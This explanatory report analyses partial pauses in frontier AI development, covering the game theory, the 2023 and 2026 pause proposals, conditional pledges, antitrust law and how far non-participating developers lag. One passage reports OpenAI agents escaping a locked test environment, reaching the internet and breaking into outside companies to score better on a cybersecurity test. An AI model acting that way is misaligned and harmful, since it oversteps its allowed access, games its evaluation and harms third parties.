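# What happens to AI progress when only some leading developers pause

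## What a partial pause is and why it is being discussed

In a partial pause, only some of the leading developers agree to halt some or all of their work on more capable AI. The idea became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development and more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned that competition keeps any one company from slowing by itself. An agreement to slow down would probably leave out at least one developer, such as a Chinese laboratory or an American rival that dislikes the terms. How much the agreement slowed AI as a whole would then depend heavily on the developers outside it, whom the signatories do not control.

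The *frontier* is the highest AI capability any developer has reached at a given date, released or not. Anthropic's Claude Mythos counted towards the frontier in April 2026 even though the company had not released it. *Pacing* means advancing capabilities deliberately slower than is possible, and a pause is the extreme case, in which they do not advance at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "pacing" more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to mean something short of a halt in which companies go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm it.

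A *participant* is a developer that has joined the pause. A *non-participant* is one that never joined and continues its work. *Defection* is when a participant resumes paused work in breach of the agreement, openly or in secret. Everyone can plan around a non-participant from the first day. A secret defector is harder to plan for, because the other participants are relying on it to pause.

### One developer, some developers, or all of them

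People who argue about "a pause" often have different cases in mind. In one case, a single developer stops without any agreement with the others and gives up its place. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that this would be easier than a joint pause. But The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarised the company's argument that a lone pause would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. If the developer that stops was not the leader, progress at the frontier may not slow at all.

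If every developer capable of frontier work stops, the frontier stops advancing for as long as they all comply. The difficulty is getting them all to sign and checking that they have stopped.

A partial pause falls between these two cases, and more of the current proposals fit this description than their wording suggests. The best-known call, in 2023, was for a pause that included "all key actors". Anthropic's conditions in 2026, which Lawfare quoted, were looser. They required a pause by "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", each able to verify that the others had stopped. A pause could meet those conditions while another capable developer kept working.

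### Why the frontier can move without its leaders

Progress at the frontier of AI comes from a few inputs. Developers need compute, meaning the specialised chips and electricity used to train and run models. They also need better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips, and researchers to find those algorithms and run experiments. More recently, AI systems have also done part of the research.

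That last input is why many people in the field expect progress to speed up. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. According to other company figures in Quartz (2026), Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and the median respondent in a March survey of 130 employees reported producing about four times as much with AI help as without. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and people judge their own productivity badly, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic's research runs four or eight times faster, but they clearly point to a speedup. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration across the industry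 to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

Each developer has its own supply of these inputs. During a partial pause, participants stop using theirs while other developers keep using theirs. Some of the unused inputs may reach those other developers, since researchers can change employers and published methods remain available.

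In a hypothetical example, capability is measured in months of progress at ordinary speed, and developer A is at 100 while developer B is at 94. A's *lead*, the number of months since A was where B is now, is six. A pauses for a year while B keeps gaining one point a month. The frontier stays at 100 for six months, until B catches up, and B then takes it to 106 by the end of the year. Without the pause, A would have taken it to 112, so the twelve-month pause has left the frontier six months behind where it would have been.

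If a third developer, C, starts at 99 and also stays outside the pause, it catches up after one month and finishes the year at 111, and the delay shrinks to one month. Persuading C to join would lengthen the delay far more than persuading A to stay paused for a second year, which would add nothing.

In this example, the pause cannot delay the frontier by more than the gap between the paused leader and the best developer still working. That limit depends on strong assumptions. B and C might speed up once A pauses, or slow down without a leader to learn from. A might also return with a year's worth of stored ideas and quickly recover the lost progress. The example still usefully shows that the length of a pause and the delay it causes are different quantities.

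### Why each developer waits for the others

Suppose there are only two developers, and each can either slow down or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each developer from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). They are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

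Both developers prefer the top-left cell, where they get safer AI and neither loses ground. The worst outcome for each is slowing alone. A does better by slowing if it expects B to slow (3 against 2), and by racing if it expects B to race (1 against 0). Once both are slowing or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone, so two developers that would both rather slow down can keep racing indefinitely because neither trusts the other to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

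Suppose A thinks B will really slow with probability *p*. Slowing then gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better for A when *p* is above one half. If slowing alone would be ruinous, worth −3 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 0.8. The more a company has to lose by slowing alone, the stronger the proof it will want that its rival has slowed too.

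Journalists usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it the classic case, in which everyone is safer if all slow together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game in the table above equally well. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other slows. If the 2s in the table are changed to 4s, racing becomes the better choice whatever B does, because 1 + 3*p* is always more than 3*p*, so trusting B to slow no longer gives A a reason to slow. In the assurance game, good verification may be enough to get both sides to slow, while in the prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties that make racing unattractive.

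The real companies' public statements fit the first game. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But a company that secretly preferred to race while its rivals slowed would have strong reason to make the same statements, so they can't establish which game the companies are playing.

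The table also leaves out a third developer, C, whose absence from the agreement makes the pause partial. Even if A and B trust each other completely, the value of slowing together depends on how far behind C is. If C is three years behind, slowing together is still worth nearly 3 to each. If C is two months behind, slowing together is much more like slowing alone, and the value in the top-left cell falls towards 0.

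### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the first prominent call for a pause on 22 March 2023, in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures.

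No lab paused. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Time, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to slowing down. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law among the developments since the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was less impressed and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

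The failure has two explanations, which concern different numbers in the payoff table. According to Lawfare, no lab could be confident that the others would follow, so *p* was too low. Amodei's explanation is that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On that view, a joint pause would have been worth little even if every lab had trusted the others to follow. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong. If both explanations are right, labs would now know how to use the extra time, but they still could not be confident that the others would follow.

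Several events in 2026 brought the question back. On 4 June Anthropic asked for a way to pause AI development worldwide, which Axios reported no frontier lab had openly done before. Some coverage, including Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as a call for an industrywide pause. But Anthropic did not propose to pause alone. Its reason, Quartz reported, was that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation the moment requires. Then on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had led the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to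 give society time to adapt.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the September endorsements

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that Washington back international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down now or specify a speed, a trigger or which companies a future limit should bind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

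The list of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386 by 19 September, the latest count available. The later additions include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. He also cited a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google. The signatories were therefore a small minority of staff, but they included several chief scientists, and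 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The list is good evidence that many senior people at the companies most likely to join a pause want the option of slowing, but it provides very little evidence about the companies most likely to stay out.

The heads of the labs went further on Saturday 12 September, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts. At 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published his essay, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. An hour later Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

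Those details include what "slow" means, and Berkowitz observed that the companies had not yet agreed on a definition. None of the four had endorsed a full halt either. Amodei (2026) became more explicit about this in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for laws that would limit its speed. The lab heads have therefore offered pacing, and a pause is its most extreme form. Developers that don't take part pose the same problem in either case, since a developer running at half speed also loses ground to one running at full speed, though more slowly than if it had paused.

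The four companies did not speak for every developer, either. Berkowitz found no sign of a similar shift in China, and Amodei himself accepts that if American companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. In the United States, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Any agreement that results from the September endorsements is therefore likely to be partial, at least at first.

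To work out what such an agreement would do, an analyst has to answer several questions in order, because each answer affects the next. What stops, for whom, and until when? Who stays outside, and how far behind are they? How long would they need to catch up with the paused leaders, and would the pause speed them up or slow them down? Could a participant secretly resume, and would the others notice in time to respond? Once everyone has resumed, how much later does a given capability arrive than it would have without the pause? Would slowing down, or holding back the non-participants, achieve more than stopping? After a pause, the analyst can also ask whether the capability data show any slowdown, and what rivals, governments and the public learned from the participants' behavior.

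## What the pause stops, whom it binds and when it ends

A six-month pause could mean that developers agree not to release new AI models, or that they agree not to train any. Under a release pause, laboratories might keep improving their AI at full speed in private, while a training pause would stop much of that work. To predict how a proposal would affect progress, we need to know which activity stops, what triggers the stop, which developers it binds, whether their promises depend on what others do, how anyone would check compliance, how long the stop lasts and what allows work to restart. Most of the 2026 proposals leave several of these questions open.

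### Training, internal use and release

A developer can pause before training a model, before using it for internal research, or before releasing it to customers. Pausing only the release slows the frontier least, because the frontier includes models that nobody outside the company has used.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that employees were already using Mythos Preview for research in March 2026, when a staff survey asked how much it raised their output. The company announced the model only in April, and gave access to only about 40 outside organisations, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A rule against release would have cost Anthropic revenue, but its researchers could still have used Mythos to build the next model. A release pause might even speed up internal work at first, because chips that would have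 served customers could run experiments instead. If the pause lasted long enough, the lost sales would leave less money for new chips.

A pause on training limits progress more directly, but "training" covers several kinds of work. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, then improve it with further rounds such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. If an agreement covers only pretraining, developers can keep improving existing models through the later rounds. Researchers could also keep testing new methods on small models and use the results when the pause ends.

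A developer could instead agree to train a new model, and perhaps sell it, but wait before using it in its own AI research. Its research would continue with the previous model, so it would lose only the extra speed the new model would have provided during the wait. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. Compared with using the new model immediately, a 14-day wait would make research about 2.6 percent slower on average over the 90 days, and a 60-day wait would make it 11 percent slower. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same 60-day wait would make research a third slower. These figures are invented, and they ignore that slower research also delays the model after next, but they show that the effect of a wait depends on how much better each new model is as well as how long the wait lasts.

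### How a pause starts and ends

The 2023 open letter asked for a pause that would begin immediately and last at least six months. If a pause is instead triggered by a dangerous test result, nobody knows in advance when it will begin, and it may never begin if the tests are weak. An analyst then has to estimate when the most advanced models will reach the danger level and how likely the testers are to notice.

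If developers know when a pause will end, they can order chips and prepare experiments for that date. If it ends only when someone judges the models safe, it might last three weeks or three years, and whoever makes that judgement has great power over the companies involved. Letting each participant judge for itself would create a new race, since the first to declare its models safe would get a head start.

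Which developers take part roughly determines the longest delay a pause can cause, as in the earlier example with developers A, B and C. Better verification doesn't raise that limit by itself, but it may persuade more developers to join.

### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

Half a year after the open letter, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out many of the missing terms. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme was still the most developed pause proposal in June 2026, in the judgement of Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* It has five steps:

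1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models.
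4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Under the scheme, developers would stop training and also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They can't restrict access to a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participating developers to offer frontier models only through an interface the developers controlled.

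The ban on publishing matters especially in a partial pause because non-participants can read what the leaders publish. Some of the non-participants' progress is *diffusion*, meaning progress that a follower makes by learning from the leader's work instead of through its own research. The two researchers wanted the ban to keep others from quickly building models with the same dangerous abilities. They were less certain that participants should stop the related research. If participants continued it in private, non-participants would learn little from it, but participants would restart with a store of improvements, which the researchers warned could cause a sudden jump in capability.

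They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it:

- In the voluntary version, developers make no commitment and decide for themselves under public pressure, and outsiders rely on whistleblowers to learn what is going on.
- In the second version, developers sign a contract with one another, watch each other and pay penalties for breaking it.
- In the third, each developer signs a separate agreement with the same auditor, who runs the tests, tells the others when a model fails and decides when work may restart.
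- In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses, and a regulator takes over the decision to restart.

The two researchers ranked the voluntary version last. They thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. They also thought governments should eventually require pausing by law.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question left out the hard part of deciding what counts as sufficient, and Alaga and Schuett did not propose a danger threshold. They also left open which models count as "similar", so a developer reading the scheme could not tell which of its projects a rival's failed test would stop.

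They acknowledged many weaknesses, and that the benefits rested on plausible reasoning, with no empirical evidence yet. A company that has signed a contract can usually pay the penalty and carry on. Developers may train their models to pass the tests. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so participants could advance during the pause without meaning to. They also noted that a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and one that was ahead might want to do so to hold back its rivals. A pause that stopped everyone equally would leave the gaps between developers unchanged, so a developer that was behind would gain only if its own models were different enough to be exempt. Whoever interpreted the undefined word "similar" would decide which models were exempt, and that decision would be worth a great deal of money.

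Later events suggest they should have taken the problem of outsiders more seriously. They accepted that a single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm, but thought worries about Chinese companies catching up were overblown. They expected the pauses to be too short for that, US export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and those companies to have little interest in frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The expectation of little interest has held up poorly, since Amodei's 2026 plan for slowing down treats Chinese projects as rivals that could pull ahead. The expectation of short pauses doesn't fit their own scheme very well, because a pause that ends only when a safety threshold is met has no guaranteed length.

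In the version with a shared auditor, it would also be difficult to keep all the developers using the same one. Testing frontier models would be profitable, so other firms would want to enter the business, and each developer could then hire the auditor whose standards suited it best. Alaga and Schuett allowed for several auditors but thought the auditors would struggle to agree on a common danger threshold. An auditor that ordered a pause might also have to defend itself in court against a client claiming lost profits, which gives it a reason to pass the model. Under the voluntary or contractual version, neither the public nor the other companies would easily notice a dangerous model supplied to one private client under a confidential contract.

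In 2023 the two researchers could name only one organisation able to act as the shared auditor, ARC Evals. It has since become METR, which Amodei used in 2026 as his example of an outside evaluator.

### What the companies offered in 2026

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that developers elsewhere had really stopped, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic did not specify which activity it would stop or for how long. It accepted that a credible pause would need a trigger, a rule for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, but proposed none of these.

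Fudan University called this a "vague willingness to participate" and pointed out that Anthropic released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. The release did not break the pledge, because neither condition had been met. Fudan also noted that there were no uniform verification standards or independent verification bodies. A promise does not restrict a company while it depends on a condition that nobody can yet meet. Anthropic also said that it would help build the missing verification systems, and outsiders can more easily hold it to that.

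In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would also give access to outside evaluators. Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to the later steps of his plan, which depend on other companies and on governments. The September commitment therefore helps check a slowdown but does not itself slow development. Such checks are useful because the June pledge depended on verification that did not exist, but evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't verify what a third developer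 is doing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, has more signatories and does not limit the pace of AI development. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the terms described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

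No signatory agreed to stop or delay anything, so the accord could slow progress only through the time that the checks take. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and no Chinese developer signed it. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as the completed goal, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord could make a later pause easier to check, because auditors would already be familiar with the companies. But under the accord they judge whether safety controls work, and they would need a wider mandate to establish that a company had stopped training.

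Two more specific proposals came out on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit he wants would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a simulation in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months.

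Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the pause for itself. For two weeks after training each new model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in any research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this period could grow over time. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

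The 14-day wait is the most precise commitment in any of these texts, but it is very small. The activity it covers and its length are clear, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. During the two weeks, Anthropic can still sell the new model or use it for safety research, though Alaga and Schuett found the boundary between safety and capability research hard to draw. The wait ends automatically, whatever anyone has learned about the model by then. The wording leaves open whether researchers may use an unfinished version before training ends, which could shorten the wait in practice.

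Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. If there are six more model generations, as he assumes, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. Häggström's criticism is fair if the wait is judged as a step towards slowing the frontier. The wait may have more value as a trial, because a company that has followed a 14-day rule will know much more about how to write a 60-day one.

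In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

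A limit on capability does not slow developers who are below it. Suppose developers A and B, at 100 and 94 in the earlier example, accept a limit of 106. A continues at full speed for six months and then has to wait. B continues at full speed for a year before reaching the limit, and by then A's six-month lead is gone. If B has not signed, it can continue past 106. Developers that are behind might find such a limit easy to accept, because it would not slow them for a while. It would stop the leader first, so it's notable that a company near the front proposed it.

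| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | Whom it binds | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Not specified | Verification exists and others near the frontier also stop or slow | Anthropic | Not specified |
| Amodei's September plan | Nothing yet | Evaluators enter first, limits on pace come later | Anthropic, for the evaluators only | Not specified |
| White House accord | Nothing | No trigger | Six signatories, voluntarily | No end date |
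| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new frontier model in AI research | Training ends | Frontier developers under the law | After 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own wait | The same | Training ends | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Going beyond a capability limit | A model reaches the limit | Developers that agree | The developer shows adequate safeguards |

### When one developer refuses

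Anthropic's June pledge depends on "other developers at or near the frontier", but the company did not name them, define "near" or specify whether it meant all of them. If it did mean all of them, a single refusal would release Anthropic from its pledge, and development would continue as before. If it meant only enough of them, the pause could go ahead without the developer that refused, which may then take the lead. Fudan University concluded from the phrase "in multiple countries" that both American and Chinese participation would be essential. On that reading, the pause could go ahead if one American company refused, but not if every Chinese laboratory did.

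A requirement that every developer join gets harder to meet as the number of developers grows. If each developer had an independent 90 percent chance of verifiably stopping, the chance that all of them would stop would be 73 percent for three developers, 53 percent for six and 35 percent for ten.

Real developers would not decide independently, because their promises to pause depend on one another. Suppose that, of five developers, A will pause if at least two others do, B and C each need three others, D needs all four, and E has no conditions. All five can pause together. If E changes its mind, D drops out because its condition is no longer met. B and C then have only two others each, so they drop out too, and A, left alone, keeps working. One refusal has ended a pause that four other developers were willing to join. If B and C had needed only two others, A, B and C would still have paused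 without D and E.

The number of companies that have endorsed a slowdown is very little help in judging whether one refusal would end it. It would be much more useful to know the smallest group with which each company would pause, but none of the 2026 statements includes this. Companies understandably keep it vague, because a company that admits it would pause with only two others gives the rest a reason to stay out.

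Even when all the conditions could be met, the developers that set them can keep waiting for one another. If E pauses and the other four continue, those four have broken no promise, because too few others have stopped for any of them. They would also keep their promises if they all paused. To stop waiting, they would need a common start date, or an outside body that collects the pledges and announces when there are enough.

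The condition can also fail later without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose A, at 100, pauses on the condition that every developer within three months of it also pauses. B, at 94, is six months behind, so the condition doesn't cover it and it keeps working. After three months B reaches 97 and is covered. Unless B then stops, A may resume, only three months into a pause it had planned for a year. An agreement can avoid this by listing the covered developers by name at the start, but then it won't cover an outsider that grows quickly. It could also apply the condition only on the first day, but then A has to stay paused while B catches up.

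Anthropic has made one promise that does not depend on its rivals. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Only Anthropic can judge whether that condition holds. Amodei didn't withdraw the June pledge, but the same essay rejects a pause, so the company probably doesn't expect to carry out the pledge soon.

### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to stop

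Even if the leading American developers agreed on all the terms, their lawyers might advise them not to sign. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, since rivals would promise one another not to build or launch new models.

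Felstead thinks the antitrust risk depends on which version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme the companies choose. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A contract between developers is the riskiest because it commits them to restricting supply. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Alaga and Schuett had imagined that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem, but they stressed that they were not antitrust experts, so Felstead's more cautious view carries more weight.

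Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a partial pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. It is therefore hard for the developers to make a pause both more credible and easier to defend in court.

The paused companies could argue that they were acting for public safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where an engineering association had banned competitive bidding by its members and claimed that price competition would endanger the public. The court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. A pause that starts only after a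 failed test and has outside monitoring would also look less like a cartel than a general promise to slow down would. But a court would surely notice that the paused companies could go on selling their existing models while facing less competition from new ones.

Legal risk can deter a company even if it might win in court. Felstead lists years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

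Conditional pledges look unilateral because each company announces its own policy, but each policy refers to what competitors will do. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers make independent commitments without discussing them with each other. They warned that a joint commitment, or even communication between developers about plans to pause, might breach the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition, Article 101(1) of its founding treaty. For the United States, they advised participants not to retaliate against developers that stay out. That seriously restricts a partial pause, because it takes away one of the few ways participants could jointly put pressure on the last holdout.

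One remedy is clearer guidance from the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants them to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help, but it would not stop a state attorney general from suing. Alaga and Schuett pointed to limited exemptions that other industries have received on matters of public importance. Felstead wants any protection to be narrow because AI developers could use a general exemption as cover for ordinary collusion.

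His cleanest solution is an act of Congress that requires developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. He considered it the least likely remedy in the near term. Amodei's November outline would also impose its 60- to 90-day wait by law, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait avoids the conspiracy problem because the company adopted it alone. A law could also bind American developers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. It would have much less influence over a laboratory in China, so a pause could be partial even if every American company obeyed it.

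## Who stays outside and how far behind they are

Once the terms of a pause are clear, an analyst needs to know which developer outside it would be the most advanced and how many months that developer is behind the paused leader.

### Listing the developers likely to continue

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), published four days after the September endorsements, describes where the four lab heads and other executives stood. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against coordination, saying that every lab already has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted no new laws and thought market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

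| Developer | Stated position on a coordinated slowdown | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind | Leaders endorse slower development | 12 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Welcomes pacing, wants broader control of it | By 16 September 2026 |
| Meta | Against; each laboratory should ensure safety itself | By 16 September 2026 |
| Nvidia | Against; each company should pace itself | By 16 September 2026 |
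| Amazon; the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai | Not among the positions Huamani collected | – |

A Chinese laboratory in the last row that has made no statement may object to a slowdown, may be waiting for its government, or may never have been asked. An analyst can assume for the calculation that it continues, but should record this as an assumption, not as a refusal. Meta stays in the same row even though Zuckerberg later signed the White House accord, because the accord sets no limit on pace.

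Developers that publish their models' weights are a separate case because if Moonshot, for example, joined a pause tomorrow, anyone with enough chips could still train its Kimi K3.1 Pro further. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among these developers, and Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December.

Researchers who dislike a pause can leave and start their own company, much as Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021. Nobody can measure in advance how far behind such a company would be. It could start from the best open-weight model, but would lack compute at first.

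### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025. To express a lead in months, an analyst looks up when the leader first reached the follower's score.

Usually, none of the leader's models has exactly the follower's score, because developers release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to estimate the lag despite this: use the frontier model that scored just above the follower, use the one just below, or fit smooth lines through the data.

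The estimated lag can vary a lot depending on the choice of comparison. According to the ECI scores that Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, which puts Kimi five months behind. That lag is probably too short, since American capability must have passed 151.6 some time before it reached 153.5. GPT-5, which scored just below Kimi, came out on 7 August 2025, and counting from that date gives a lag of eight and a half months. A straight line between the two American models crosses 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of just under seven months.

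Converting a gap in points to months by assuming a fixed rate of progress is also risky. Epoch AI found in the same comparison that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. But OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### The gaps in late 2026

Recent leads among the top American laboratories have lasted weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on 9 November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

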